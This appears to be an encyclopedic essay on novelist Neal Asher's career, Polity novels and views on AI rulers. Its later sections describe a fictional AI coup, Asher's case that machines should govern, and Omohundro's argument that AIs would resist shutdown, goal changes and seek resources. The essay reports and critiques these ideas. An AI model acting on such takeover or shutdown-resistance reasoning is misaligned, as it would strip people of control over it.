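# Neal Asher: the career and public views of the author of the Polity novels

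## How did Asher become a published novelist?

Neal Asher (born in Billericay, Essex, in 1961) is a British science-fiction writer. He writes mostly space opera, which features large-scale adventure and war among the stars. Most of his novels are set in the Polity, a future human civilisation that spans many worlds and is governed by artificial intelligences (AIs). He started writing at sixteen, but his first full-length novel to be published, *Gridlinked*, came out from the London publisher Macmillan in 2001, the year he turned 40. In *Interview for Angelica Jones* (2013), Asher describes the time between as 25 years of "running at the publishing wall with my head".

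### Factories, grass and an unsold fantasy

Asher's mother was a schoolteacher and his father lectured in applied mathematics. Both read science fiction, and he says "I blame my parents" in SFFWorld's *Interview with Neal Asher* (2006). They passed books on to him, including E. C. Tubb's Dumarest saga, a series of interstellar adventures. After reading a lot of Tubb, he wrote a science-fiction story in class. A teacher praised it, which he recalls as about the first compliment he had ever had for his schoolwork. He was also interested in electronics, painting, chemistry and microscopy, but he settled on writing in his late teens or early twenties because it could include all the others. In *Cult of Me Interview*, Asher (2020) calls this his "pat answer" and admits that it leaves out the thrill he gets from hearing the Beatles' "Paperback Writer".

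In the meantime he worked in engineering. According to *Biog*, the life history on his website, he first worked for a firm that made steel furniture and went bankrupt soon after he left. He then operated a milling machine for another company, which sent him to college on day release to study mechanical and production engineering. At 25 he moved to a high-tech machining firm, where he eventually programmed computerised machine tools. By then his writing had earned him a sandwich toaster for a rhyme and five pounds for a story. He began to write regularly while at the machining firm. He joined a postal workshop, whose members sent each other their work for criticism, and stayed for ten years. He also took an English A level at night school.

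Another factory job went badly, and by then he could no longer stand factories or the smell of machine coolant, so he started working for himself, cutting grass, felling trees and trimming hedges. In an interview from about 2003, "A Couple of Pints at the Quart Pot", Asher dates the change to "round about 1987". His own biography implies about 1989, since it has him spending three years at a firm he joined at 25. The new trade suited a writer because grass stops growing in winter, and he spent the winters at the word processor.

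Asher first wrote fantasy. He told the review blog Fantasy Book Critic in 2007 that he had started in longhand with a fountain pen, then moved to a manual typewriter, an electric one and a green-screen word processor. He completed a trilogy (*The Staff of Sorrows*, *Assassin out of Twilight* and *The Yellow Tower*) and the first book of another. No publisher took any of them, but he says that writing them taught him to finish a long book, when he had once struggled to fill a page. Each year he bought a writers' handbook, circled every publisher of science fiction and posted a synopsis and sample chapters to one after another. In *How it Happens*, an article he wrote after *Gridlinked* came out, he recalls printing drafts on the backs of the rejection letters. By his count, he had seven unpublished novels when Macmillan took him on. That number fits the four fantasies, a contemporary novel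 called *Frog Wine*, and the early versions of *Gridlinked* and its successor *The Skinner*.

### The small presses

Asher got into print through the small presses, which were tiny publishers and magazines, often run from somebody's home. He came across them in the 1980s while looking for anyone who might publish him. He ordered whatever looked like science fiction or fantasy, noticed that most of the stories were science fiction, and switched from writing fantasy to writing it. The switch was not very hard, because the magic in his fantasy was really advanced technology.

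Shortly before his luck turned, Asher wrote "Getting There", an article for beginners about submitting stories to magazines. A writer bought a few magazines, learned what their editors liked, found the addresses of more magazines in the advertisements, and sent a story with a stamped envelope for the reply. Replies could take months because editors had other jobs and read submissions in their spare time. Some published only one issue a year, and one of Asher's stories took three years to appear.

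Payment was usually a free copy of the magazine or, with luck, ten or twenty pounds. Asher's best fee was £60 from *Scheherazade* for a ten-thousand-word story, a little over half a penny a word. The story must be "The Halfman's Cellar" (1994), the only one in his list *Short Stories* that *Scheherazade* split over two issues. The magazines had circulations of a few hundred copies, many of which went to other writers, and advertised mainly in each other, so an author could become well known among their readers and remain unknown to everyone else.

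The magazines also closed quickly. Asher estimated that twenty failed for every one that got more than a few hundred readers. It took him at least five years to get his first story accepted, and the magazine closed before printing it. *Night Dreams* closed after printing half of a later story, "The Gurnard", and another small magazine, *Kimota*, printed the whole story in 1998.

Asher gave practical reasons at the time for continuing to write for the small press. Large publishers, he wrote, received two or three hundred manuscripts a week and might publish two or three of them a year, and many would only look at work sent by an agent. Small-press editors read what they received and sometimes explained what was wrong with it. The magazines also reviewed one another, so a beginner could collect reviews.

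### From "Another England" to *Runcible Tales*

Asher's first published story, "Another England", appeared in issue 14 of *Back Brain Recluse* in autumn 1989, and he received one copy of the magazine for it. In the story, a man's frozen brain tissue runs a cyborg player in a sport like American football, and his owners then use him up killing some revolutionaries. It contains very little of the Polity, which Asher developed bit by bit in the stories that followed. His list has about thirty stories with magazine dates between 1989 and 2000, including eight from 1994.

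The novella *Mindgames: Fool's Mate* (1992) was the first work to earn Asher real money. In it, gods make a dead contract killer fight warriors from every age of history, over and over, on a vast plain. Asher had written it for a postal workshop. He sent it to Club 199, a new firm planning to sell short paperbacks at airports for £1.99, which offered him a single payment of £1,000, more than sixteen times his best fee for a story. He told Paul Kane in an interview in about 2005 that he had to make it 10,000 words longer. Asher gives the publisher as "Gordon McGregor's Club 199" and the year as 1992, but bibliographies list the book differently. SF Encyclopedia's *Asher, Neal* names the same publisher as Gordon McGregor of Ross-on-Wye, while Author Wars' *Mindgames*, a record in an online book database, names Club 199 and gives the year as 1993.

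Club 199 did not last. In "Getting There" Asher blamed the firm for organising its printing but neglecting its advertising. Twenty years later he thought that changes to the Net Book Agreement, under which British publishers fixed the prices shops charged, had ended it. He had also signed a contract with another publisher, New Guild, which got into the same trouble.

He had meant his next novella, *The Parasite* (1996), for Club 199 as well, but it went to Tanjen, a small press in Leicester. It is about an ice miner who comes home from deep in the Solar System with something alive inside him. Tanjen then published *The Engineer*, a story collection and the first book to feature the Polity. The collection almost certainly came out in 1998, though SF Encyclopedia gives 1999. Author Wars' *The Engineer* dates the first printing to 1998, and *Asher, Neal 1961–*, a reference entry at Encyclopedia.com,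 cites a July 1998 review by John D. Owen. Owen thought Asher would find many more readers if he could flesh out his stories into full-length works.

Tanjen made handsome books but failed, which Asher blamed on distribution. In the Quart Pot interview, he explained that a bookshop ordering from Macmillan gets many titles in one box, whereas a small publisher has to send out a single book, and the sale isn't worth the trouble.

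Two smaller works came out in 1999. *Runcible Tales* is a 66-page booklet of five Polity stories. In Asher's future, a runcible is a gateway for instant travel between worlds. He took the word from Edward Lear's nonsense verse, partly because it sounded like "ansible", Ursula K. Le Guin's name for a device that sends messages instantly. Asher and Author Wars' *Runcible Tales* both name the publisher as Piper's Ash, while SF Encyclopedia lists Salisbury Editions. Salisbury Editions may be an imprint of Piper's Ash, since SF Encyclopedia places it in Chippenham, where other records place Piper's Ash. *Mason's Rats* collects three short comic stories, later adapted for the screen, about rats clever enough to use tools. Graeme Hurry, the editor of *Kimota*, printed it as a booklet and handed it out at a convention to publicise the magazine. The third rat story and another story, "Sucker", each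 earned Asher a British Fantasy Society nomination that year.

After ten years in print, Asher had published only two novellas, a collection and two booklets, and two of his publishers had collapsed or were about to.

### The Macmillan contract

Peter Lavery telephoned Asher just before Christmas 1999. He had read the synopsis and sample chapters of *Gridlinked* and wanted the rest, which Asher emailed five minutes later. In *Update and a Steam Punk Robot*, Asher identifies Lavery as the editorial director who took him on.

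In 2004 a Czech interviewer asked Asher, more or less, what had changed after nearly two decades of sending submissions to the same firms. In *Czech Interview*, the version he later posted online, Asher (2020) says first that he had climbed "one rung at a time with people stepping on my fingers". He also gives a good deal of credit to timing, since interest in science fiction had revived and Lavery was looking for science-fiction and fantasy writers to enlarge Macmillan's list. It may also have helped that the top sheet of his submission was a full-colour copy of a review of *The Engineer* from *SFX*, a national magazine, and that he had just built a website to display his other work.

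Asher is guessing here at another man's reasons, and he says "perhaps" and "maybe" himself, but the guess is sensible. The review existed only because Tanjen had published the book, and without the small-press years he would have had little to put on the website. The small presses never made him known to the general public, but they gave him something to show when an editor happened to be looking. He was accepted without an agent, a route his own article had described as close to hopeless.

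After a month without contacting Macmillan, Asher decided that *Gridlinked* was too short for the market. He wrote to say that he could extend it and to offer *The Skinner* as well. Almost at once he received a reader's report that called the book good but also too short. Lavery suggested a meeting. In the three days before it, Asher added ten thousand words, because he thought a publisher would want to see that an author can produce. He also brought his novellas, his collections and copies of his reviews. He, Lavery and the reader talked for seven hours, first in an Italian restaurant in the Strand and then in a wine bar.

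The offer arrived a week later, in 2000. It was for three books, with payment in stages. They were *Gridlinked*, its sequel *The Line of Polity*, and *The Skinner*. Asher had already written a synopsis and about 30,000 words of the sequel for a bursary he did not get. He later threw away the synopsis and all but 2,000 of the words because knowing where the story went bored him.

### Doubling the book

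In *Gridlinked*, a government agent, Ian Cormac, is sent to find out who destroyed a runcible and the colony around it. Asher has given the book's original length as 56,000, 65,000 and 70,000 words. The lowest figure comes from *How it Happens*, the account closest to the events, and is consistent with the 65,000 figure if that includes what he added in those three days. He then expanded the book to about 135,000 words in a couple of months.

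Much of the new material came from the reader's report. Simon Kavanagh, who wrote the report and later became a literary agent, suggested expanding the second plotline, which follows the villain, Arian Pelter. Asher had already been considering this because he found Pelter too simple. While expanding the plotline, he invented Mr Crane, an insane brass android who became a favourite with readers. He has told his novels from both the villains' and the heroes' sides ever since. Staff at Macmillan worried that he had padded the book because he wrote so fast, but when they read it, they preferred it to the original. He advises writers in the same position to develop plotlines and never to pad existing scenes with dialogue and description.

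Lavery then edited the book in pencil, sentence by sentence, and returned the typescript with an eraser, telling Asher to accept whichever changes he wanted. Asher rubbed some out. Where Lavery had misunderstood a passage, Asher rewrote it, reasoning that he had not been clear enough. A copy editor then went through the book. The number of corrections dismayed Asher at first, though he later learned that it was low for the trade, and he thought he had probably learned more in that month than in the previous five years. The experience also changed his view of small-press editors. He had praised their criticism in "Getting There", but by 2003 he was saying that a writer gets no real editing until a big publisher takes him on.

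Macmillan published *Gridlinked* in 2001 as a large-format paperback of 426 pages, priced at £10, according to Author Wars' *Gridlinked*. Asher kept cutting grass for a couple of years after the contract, until he was sure he could live on his writing. Later accounts say he stopped in about 2003, but in the Quart Pot interview, from around spring that year, he was just starting his second summer without cutting grass. His last season was therefore probably 2001.

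## What did he write, and how do the series fit together?

Asher had published 28 novels by the end of 2026, starting with *Gridlinked*. Twenty-three are set in the Polity and span more than nine hundred years of its history, which he did not write in chronological order. The other five are set in two separate futures.

### From scattered stories to one setting

Asher had almost no plan for the Polity and says he only wanted a far future in which he could tell any story. In "Building the Polity", an essay on his website, he traces it to a small-press story about an agent who steals a sample of exotic metal from the hull of an alien ship. The theft leaves the agent horribly injured, but a "doctor mycelium" inside him, a medical technology modelled on fungus, keeps his body going, and he delivers a weapon that destroys the metal. Huge crab-like aliens and Horace Blegg, a mysterious man who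 works for the ruling AIs, came out of this story. Its plot matches "Always With You", one of the *Runcible Tales*.

Other stories followed with little to connect them. In one, people lived as parasites inside giant floating snails, and in another, in the bladders of enormous seaweeds. A third was about a collector hunting for Golem, the Polity's androids, which have AI minds. For *Gridlinked*, Asher wanted a setting big enough for all the stories he had told and those he still wanted to tell, and he began tying them together. "Dragon in the Flower", in which the agent Ian Cormac first meets a giant alien named Dragon, appears word for word in the novel.

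The runcibles connect the worlds of the setting because people mostly travel by them rather than by ship. In *Gridlinked*, Cormac investigates the destruction of a runcible on the planet Samarkand, a disaster that killed thirty thousand people and caused an ice age there.

*The Skinner* (2002) started with a nightmare. In it, Asher was standing on a bridge, watching what he thought were trout, when one raised a leech's mouth out of the water. Later, long blue hands reached out of a jungle and grabbed a man, who ended up skinned on a flat rock, still moving. Asher could not tell whether he was the man. He turned the dream into the story "Spatterjay", set on an ocean world where leeches spread a virus that makes their prey immortal, giving them an endless supply of food. A ship's crew hunts a captain whom the virus has turned into a monster, the Skinner. Asher also traces the leech to a textbook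 on parasitic worms that a vet lent him.

He made the novel by putting characters from "Spatterjay" and from the floating-snail story on the same planet. Three travellers arrive there. Erlin has lived so long that she needs a reason to go on. Sable Keech is a policeman who has been dead for seven hundred years and is still chasing criminals. Janer carries the eyes of a hornet hive mind, a single intelligence spread over many insects. Asher got the idea for the hive mind while repointing a Victorian house, when a large hornet inspected his bucket of mortar and then his work on the wall.

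### Agent Cormac and Spatterjay

For several years Asher alternated between the Cormac novels and other books. He had found it constraining to have to look things up in *Gridlinked* while he wrote its sequel, and he felt freer with a story set centuries later.

The Cormac novels are *Gridlinked* (2001), *The Line of Polity* (2003), *Brass Man* (2005), *Polity Agent* (2006) and *Line War* (2008). Cormac works for the security service of Earth Central, the AI that heads the Polity's government. At first he is "gridlinked", or connected to the AI network by hardware in his skull, but he has to give up the link to recover his humanity. He investigates separatist terrorists and Dragon, an entity made up of four living spheres, each miles across. Dragon may be older than human history, or it may be lying about its age.

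His cases lead to Jain technology, which an ancient alien race left behind. It grows through other machines like a plant and takes them over. It gives its users great power but also takes control of them. In *The Line of Polity* it spreads through a starship, the *Occam Razor*, while civil war approaches on Masada, a planet ruled by a brutal theocracy. By *Line War* an AI that has merged with the technology is attacking the Polity itself. When Asher was more than 100,000 words into that book, he told Fantasy Book Critic that he was ending the series because each volume left him with more backstory to explain in the next.

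The three Spatterjay novels are *The Skinner*, *The Voyage of the Sable Keech* (2006) and *Orbus* (2009). They depend on an old war with the prador, the crab-like aliens of the early stories. The Polity had relied on runcibles for travel and had too few ships to face the heavily armoured prador fleet, so it retreated for years. But its AI-run factory stations eventually outbuilt the prador, who abhor AI. During the war a pirate, Spatterjay Hoop, captured millions of people on the planet now named after him. The planet's virus made its hosts nearly indestructible, and Hoop used prador technology to turn his captives into mindless slaves for the aliens.

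In *The Skinner*, a prador comes to Spatterjay to kill the surviving witnesses to its crimes. In *The Voyage of the Sable Keech*, Taylor Bloc, a walking corpse like Keech, retraces Keech's journey in search of immortality. *Orbus* moves from the planet to the Graveyard, a lawless region between the Polity and the prador kingdom. Asher used the trilogy to explore what endless life does to people. It also turns out to share a threat with the Cormac books, because the Spatterjay virus derives from Jain technology and contains the blueprint for Jain soldiers.

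### Mr Crane and Penny Royal

Asher gave two minor characters larger roles because readers liked them. The first was Mr Crane, the brass Golem from *Gridlinked*. Asher built the third Cormac novel, *Brass Man*, around him, telling Crane's story alongside the main plot. He also wanted to attack an assumption he associates with *Star Trek*, that an android is always a good guy who won't kill anybody.

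Asher says in Barnes & Noble's *All About A.I., Sprawling Future Histories, and Dino-Men* that readers told him how much they had enjoyed Crane, but that writing *Brass Man* was his own choice, because he is a fan at heart and had enjoyed writing the character. Both could have influenced him, since he was more than halfway through the book in about spring 2003, two years after *Gridlinked* came out.

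Penny Royal is a rogue AI, meaning one that has broken with the Polity's government, and it looks like a giant black sea urchin. It first appeared in "Alien Archaeology", a story in the American magazine *Asimov's*, as what Asher calls a "throwaway character", the mad scientist people hired when they needed something complicated done. He brought it back in *The Technician* (2010), where it became enigmatic and dangerous. Both he and his readers liked it, and his reading about swarm robots gave him more to do with it. In *SFX Interview*, Asher says his readers are "a little bit responsible" for the three novels about it that followed. That seems about right, since they showed him which character to keep, but he worked out why anyone would want to read the novels.

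Those novels are the Transformation trilogy: *Dark Intelligence* (2015), *War Factory* (2016) and *Infinity Engine* (2017). During the prador war, orders that no soldier should have to obey drove Penny Royal insane, and it slaughtered troops on its own side. Since then it has sold people whatever transformation they most want, always with grotesque results. Thorvald Spear, a soldier who died in the war, comes back to life a century later and sets out to take revenge on Penny Royal. He hires Isobel Satomi, a crime lord and one of the AI's victims, to take him there. He then cheats her, and she hunts him. But Penny Royal may be trying to atone.

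Asher wrote first drafts of all three books before any came out. In his earlier series, each published volume had fixed the facts for the next. In SFFWorld's 2015 *Neal Asher Interview*, he explains that this new approach let him change book one to suit book three, or put a character in the background early so that readers would recognise it later.

### Rise of the Jain and Time's Shadow

The critic Russell Letson thought the Transformation books had taken the Polity as far as it could go. After reading the next novel, he wrote in *Russell Letson Reviews The Soldier by Neal Asher* (2018) that he might have been wrong.

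The Rise of the Jain trilogy consists of *The Soldier* (2018), *The Warship* (2019) and *The Human* (2020). In earlier books the Jain were an extinct race, known only by what they had left behind. The main character is Orlandine, a "haiman", or combination of human and AI, who first appeared in *Polity Agent*. Dragon wakes her after two hundred years frozen, and together they guard an accretion disc, a vast disc of matter in space, that swarms with Jain technology. They surround it with thousands of weapons platforms. Orlandine then decides to clear the disc by dropping a black hole into it, and learns too late that someone tricked her into it. A Jain warship escapes from a prison five million years old, and the Polity has to seek an alliance with the prador.

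Time's Shadow, the current trilogy, brings back characters from several earlier series. The first book, *Dark Diamond*, came out in hardback on 10 April 2025, according to Hunts Bookshop. Penny Royal has left a black diamond to Captain Blite, and somebody is trying to kill him. According to Bookreporter, whenever Blite dies, the diamond turns time back to a moment before his death, and he has to relive it until he finds a way to escape. Each escape also releases a flash that reveals possible futures. The flashes attract the prador, Cormac and an AI named Straeger, who wants the diamond's power.

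*Dark Agent* followed on 14 May 2026. In Pan Macmillan's description, Straeger has bred an army of prador with the Spatterjay virus, and Earth Central and the prador kingdom form an uneasy alliance against it, while Blite and Cormac are stuck in a war zone with a damaged ship. The final volume, *Dark Horizon*, is due on 15 April 2027. Pan Macmillan describes a fight to stop Straeger from seizing time travel for itself, with Penny Royal's intentions still unknown.

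### Why the story order differs from the publication order

Asher keeps a dated history of the Polity to avoid contradicting himself. He posted it as *Chronology* on a readers' forum, and *Series:Polity Universe*, an entry in the online science-fiction database ISFDB, has a fuller version. The Cormac novels run from 2434 to 2444, while *The Skinner*, the second book he published with Macmillan, takes place in 3056. He alternated between the two series, jumping back and forth over six centuries, and later set new stories in the gap. Transformation, which begins soon after *The Technician*, and Rise of the Jain both come before *The Skinner*.

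He has also written prequels about the prador war and Cormac's youth. The two earliest, *Prador Moon* and *Shadow of the Scorpion*, added to the confusion because Night Shade Books published them first in the United States, while Macmillan was publishing the series in Britain.

The table lists the novels outside the main series in story order. Asher's own lists do not place *Weaponized* or *Jack Four*, so their positions come from Goodreads' unofficial *Polity Universe (chronological) Series*.

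| Novel | Published | Position in the Polity's history |
|---|---|---|
| *Weaponized* | 2022 | Before *Prador Moon*, according to Goodreads |
| *Prador Moon* | 2006 | 2310, start of the prador war |
| *War Bodies* | 2023 | Late in the war, which ends in 2350 |
| *Shadow of the Scorpion* | 2008 | After the war, before *Gridlinked* (2434) |
| *The Technician* | 2010 | About 2457, twenty years after *The Line of Polity* |
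| *Jack Four* | 2021 | Between *Orbus* (3079) and *Hilldiggers*, according to Goodreads |
| *Hilldiggers* | 2007 | 3230 |

*Prador Moon* shows how the war began. At the first diplomatic meeting, a prador picks up the human ambassador and cuts him in two. *Shadow of the Scorpion* follows Cormac from childhood into the army, as memories of a scorpion-shaped war drone haunt him. In *War Bodies*, a young man named Piper discovers that his father has built experimental machinery into his bones (Letson, 2023, *Russell Letson Reviews War Bodies by Neal Asher*). Piper leads an army of cyborgs against a prador occupation and has to decide how far he may control his followers.

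*The Technician* returns to Masada and explains its gabbleducks, animals that speak nonsense in human language. They descend from the Atheter, a race that gave up its intelligence two million years ago to escape the endless wars that Jain technology had brought. The hero of *Jack Four* is one of twenty human clones for sale to the prador, and has knowledge that no clone should have. In *Hilldiggers*, a Polity ambassador goes to two planets that have fought a terrible war. The title refers to warships whose weapons can throw up mountain ranges.

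Writing the books out of chronological order has caused Asher problems. *The Skinner* has clever war drones, shaped like living creatures, that date from the prador war. The Cormac books, set between that war and *The Skinner*, have only simple drones. He explained this by deciding that the AIs had built the lifelike drones to frighten the enemy and had chosen less independent models after the war. Similarly, Penny Royal's technology is missing from books set later, which he explains by saying that the AIs banned it and kept it secret. He cheerfully admits that both explanations are patches, but they fit governments that already hide a lot.

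New readers often ask Asher where to begin. In *Where do I Start?*, he passes on two answers from his fans. One is to start with *Prador Moon* and follow the order of events in the story. The other is to read the Cormac series, then Spatterjay, then the later trilogies, which are easier to follow after the earlier books. The second seems better for anyone who plans to read most of the books, because it is closer to the order in which Asher worked out the setting. He also says that many readers began in the middle and managed perfectly well.

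### *Cowl* and the cost of changing history

*Cowl* (2004) was Asher's first novel outside the Polity. It began as a novella that stayed in his files after its intended publisher gave up. When Macmillan was about to offer him a second contract, he wanted another three books and a change from Cormac, and he thought the novella had enough unused ideas to become one of them.

Two factions from the far future are fighting a war through time. Cowl, a human turned into something else by forced evolution, has fled to the beginning of life on Earth and seems to be trying to wipe out human history. He owns a huge beast that sheds "tors", living time machines that clamp on to people and drag them back to him. One attaches to Polly, a girl from the near future, and also pulls Tack, a vat-grown assassin, into the past. Asher felt that most time-travel stories ignored the far longer stretch before human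 history, so he sends Polly back beyond the age of the dinosaurs.

Time travel in the book takes an enormous amount of energy, and the amount depends on a traveller's place on a "probability slope", which can be pictured as a hillside of possible histories. The lower the traveller is, the more energy a journey needs, and at the bottom no amount is enough. Powered by Robots' *Book Review of “Cowl” by Neal Asher* (2023) explains that this gives Cowl a weapon. He does not have to kill his enemies if he can push them to the bottom of a slope, where they can never reach him.

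The rule works better as a limit on the plot than as an explanation of the physics. A reader on Hardcover points out that nuclear bombs can go off in the Jurassic without affecting the future, and dismisses the talk of slopes as mostly "bafflegab". That is fair if one wants a theory of time, but in the story the slope makes time travel risky and gives both sides something to lose.

### The Owner

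The Owner trilogy consists of *The Departure* (2011), *Zero Point* (2012) and *Jupiter War* (2013). Asher wrote it partly to get away from the Polity. He believes a writer who stays in one setting goes stale, and he told SFFWorld he came back refreshed. Some fans attacked him for leaving, but he also gained new readers through the books.

The trilogy grew out of "Proctors", "The Owner" and "Tiger Tiger", three stories in *The Engineer*. Their Owner is a ruler some ten thousand years old who strictly limits the population of his worlds and confines people to certain areas. Asher wrote the stories when he still believed environmental groups' warnings of doom. He had stopped believing them by the time he wrote the novels, and because he had said so little in the stories about the Owner's origins, he was free to invent any Earth he liked. In *Neal Asher on the science that inspired the Owner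 series*, Asher says he chose a near-future dystopia because he had never written one.

In *The Departure* a world government, the Committee, rules an overcrowded Earth that is running out of resources. People carry identity implants, and the robots that police them have guns that read identities. The Committee also has a device for inflicting pain. It has decided that twelve billion people must die and plans to kill them with weapons on a space station. Pan Macmillan's synopsis begins with Alan Saul waking in a crate on its way to an incinerator, with no memory except of pain and his torturer's face. A rogue AI named Janus runs on forbidden hardware in his skull. Saul sets out to kill the torturer and then to bring down the Committee. As he merges with machines, he begins to become the Owner.

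Overpopulation creates the crisis, but in a 2017 interview Asher said the dystopia centres on the state's control of how people live and even how they think. He says all the technology in the first book is plausible, citing real robots, identity implants and brain-computer links. *Zero Point* goes further, with a government that fuses people and machines into the "proctors" of the early story. It also introduces a faster-than-light drive based on the physicist Miguel Alcubierre's idea of a warp in space. Asher bought books on the physics for the trilogy, which he had never done for a novel before.

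He returned to this future in *World Walkers* (2024), a separate novel that began with a dream. In the dream, someone was putting dead flies into the capsules of an inhaler and forcing it on a captive, who escaped to another world. Asher turned this into a 40,000-word novella, "Fly Pills", but it felt like a glimpse of something larger and explained too much that it should have shown. In the novel, the Committee's Inspectorate experiments on Ottanger, a rebel and mutant, who then finds that he can cross into alternate worlds. He later meets the Fenris, an evolved human from the far future who engineered the mutation. As the book grew past 60,000 words, Asher realised that the Committee was not enough of an antagonist, so he added a second dystopia.

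## Why does he put artificial intelligences in charge?

Asher borrowed the idea. He told SFFWorld in 2006 that in the Polity books he had "run with the AIs-in-charge idea" of Iain M. Banks, the Scottish novelist whose Culture series describes a rich, star-spanning society run by artificial minds. Asher has also argued, speaking for himself, that machines would govern better than people do. He made this argument piecemeal in interviews over about fourteen years, and not all of its parts are consistent with each other.

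### How the AIs rule

In *An introduction to Neal Asher's Polity Universe books*, Asher starts the history in the early years of space travel, when nations, moon governments and large corporations all used AIs for their own gain. A scientist named Iverus Skaidon linked his mind directly to an AI and invented faster-than-light travel just before the link destroyed his mind. People scattered to the stars, and soon afterwards the AIs took over in a "relatively bloodless coup", the Quiet War. In a timeline from 2006, Asher dates Skaidon's invention to 2190 and the takeover to somewhere between 2050 and 2250. If both accounts are right, the takeover happened between 2190 and 2250.

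A passage in *Brass Man*, quoted in *Quiet War*, a 2026 essay on a reader's website, describes a "slow usurpation of human political and military power". According to the passage, people had always despised their human leaders, soon saw that the AIs ran everything better, and were too comfortable to revolt. It reads like an encyclopedia entry. Asher often heads his chapters with extracts from imaginary reference works, so the opinion belongs to someone in the story, even if Asher has said similar things himself.

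The resulting government has a simple structure, which Asher described to Kane. Only an AI can control a runcible, and the AI that runs a planet's runcible is usually its governor too. Earth Central rules from Earth. People have considerable freedom, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Brass Man*, but the AIs make all the important decisions. In *Interview for Ali Mirenayat*, a 2017 exchange, Asher (2020) calls the result utopian. Nobody goes short of anything, medicine has cured every human ill, people can potentially live forever, and most of the fighting happens at the border.

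The Separatists want to be free of AI rule. Most people are content with it, so the Separatists have little hope of winning mass support and turn to terrorism instead ("because that works, doesn't it?", Asher adds). Better police technology has not eliminated them because, as a chapter opening in *Gridlinked* explains, criminals improve their equipment too.

### The argument from tools

Asher explained his view at greatest length in the Quart Pot interview of about 2003, when the interviewer asked whether reviewers were right to compare the Polity with the Culture. Asher said that Banks had got the future "absolutely right". He argued that people make tools to do things better than they can themselves, as pliers grip harder than a hand, and that they are now making machines that think. One day those machines will think better than people, he said, and then "they will naturally take over",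 violently or otherwise. He expected AIs to be better managers, partly because they can work round the clock and never have a hangover. He also admitted to "a cynical view of human nature", which he said the news confirmed, and could hardly think of a way for humans to govern themselves "without stuffing it up".

In 2004 another interviewer, Tomas L. Martin, asked whether people were right to be wary of machines replacing them. Asher guessed that they were, because humans would build the machines, which "might take on our nasty traits". But he agreed with Banks that the machines would probably be better than us, because they would have "no glands". When Martin asked whether a machine could ever do a politician's job, Asher replied that it shouldn't be too difficult to program in the ability to lie and talk bollocks.

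Asher explained the point about glands more fully in 2017. He said the Polity's AIs are benevolent and lack the evolved drives behind human politicians' "scramble for power and money."

The pliers also appear in *Into The Machine*, an old article that Asher reposted in 2007, where they lead to a different conclusion. He treats every tool as an extension of its user. Pliers extend the hand, books extend the memory and a computer extends the mind. The connection between user and tool keeps getting closer, from the mouse and voice recognition to pacemakers, artificial limbs wired into the nerves, and the implants that the researcher Kevin Warwick was trying out to link himself to a computer. He argues that once a replacement part works better than the original, people will want it whether they need it or not. By the time anybody can build a machine capable of destroying humanity, people will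 have upgraded themselves to match it, and it will be hard to tell humans from machines. Asher cheerfully points out that this refutes much of the plot of *Gridlinked*. In *Death Ray Magazine Interview*, he again thought this blurring more likely than a takeover.

These two conclusions are hard to reconcile as forecasts, because if people and machines merge, there is no separate group of AIs to take over or separate public for them to manage. Asher might not mind, since he has often denied being a forecaster. He told Kane that his stories were not predictions, and wrote in an October 2010 blog post that he hadn't "got a clue what's going to happen". He also told *Death Ray* that he would drop an accurate picture of humans and machines if it turned out to be boring. Setting the forecasts aside leaves his judgement that AI rulers, if we had them, would be better than the ones we have now.

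### Would better managers be kinder?

Asher's argument has a gap even before the question of kindness. Pliers grip better than fingers, but they have never taken over from the hand. For thinking machines to end up in charge, somebody has to give them the work or they have to seize it. Asher's fictional history explains this better than his interview does, because in it nations and corporations had already put AIs to work for their own advantage. *Quiet War* argues that this makes his takeover more realistic than the one in the *Terminator* films, where a machine decides in microseconds to exterminate humanity. Banks, employers and governments already delegate decisions to automated systems, as do individuals for convenience. European law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but the essay also cites researchers who expect the overseers to rubber-stamp whatever the machine recommends.

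A better manager is better at reaching a goal, but the goal may still be a bad one. A very capable administrator could organise a famine efficiently. Asher's case therefore depends on the other half of his argument, that AIs would lack the drives that make human rulers bad.

The evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel defends a stronger version of this in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* (2015). He holds that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive or, more exactly, to reproduce. Computers don't mind being switched off. If that remained true of much cleverer machines, an AI ruler would have no reason of its own to cling to power.

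The standard objection comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in a 2008 paper called "The Basic AI Drives". A reader quoted its abstract in the comments on *Pursuant to Last Post’s Comment Thread about Machine Suffering…*, a post on the website of Peter Watts, a novelist Asher admires. Omohundro expects AI systems in general to protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, and almost all of them to resist changes to their goals. A machine whose only goal was to run trains on time would have a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it or reprogramming it to run buses instead, because it would then run fewer trains on time. It would also have a reason to acquire more track, because it could then run more. It would have these reasons without glands or a history of evolution, so the scramble for power that Asher blames on human biology could come back as a side effect of having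 almost any goal.

Omohundro's abstract ends with how to use his insights to design technology that is good for humanity, so he does not conclude that AI must turn out badly. But he thinks somebody has to design goodwill into an AI, whereas Asher seems to expect an AI to have it because it has no glands.

According to Prospect's *Lock up your laptops*, an AI without human consciousness could decide to eliminate people without any conscience to stop it. Adrian Tchaikovsky, who wrote the robot novel *Service Model*, says in the Nautilus interview *What we misunderstand about robots* that hormones from our internal organs determine what we feel about things, and that this motivates our thoughts. If he is right, removing the glands would remove pity as well as greed, and an AI's human builders would have to supply some other motive. Relying on human builders brings back the worry about nasty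 traits that Asher raised in 2004 and then set aside.

Asher could reply that an AI government doesn't have to be perfect, only better than politicians. I think this is the best part of his case, and anyone who shares his opinion of politicians will see its appeal. But bad human governments end. *Quiet War* quotes Elon Musk's 2018 warning that an evil human dictator will at least die one day, while an AI could rule forever. The comfort of the Polity's citizens explains why they don't rebel, but it doesn't answer this warning, because they might need to rebel if their rulers changed.

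### Golems and war machines

Asher is less trusting of artificial intelligences in his fiction than in his interviews. In the Quart Pot conversation, the interviewer asked whether a Golem would be a moral person unless it went mad, as Mr Crane had. Asher guessed that the interviewer was leading up to the Three Laws of Robotics, and answered "No, basically". Under these laws, from Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot must not harm a human, must obey orders, and may protect itself only if the first two laws permit. Asher said he likes a scene in which someone tells a Golem that it can't kill him, the Golem asks why, and then there is a thump. Later in the interview, he suggested that androids who rip people's heads off might be his answer to Asimov. In an alphabet of his favourite things, he chose the Terminator for T "because the Golem owe him a lot".

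So nothing built into a Golem guarantees that it will behave well, and the larger AIs are no safer. Penny Royal slaughtered troops on its own side. In the Cormac books, the civilisation that produced Earth Central also produced drones and warships that have lost their place in society and come to despise humanity. According to Asher's introduction, Jain technology is most dangerous in their hands.

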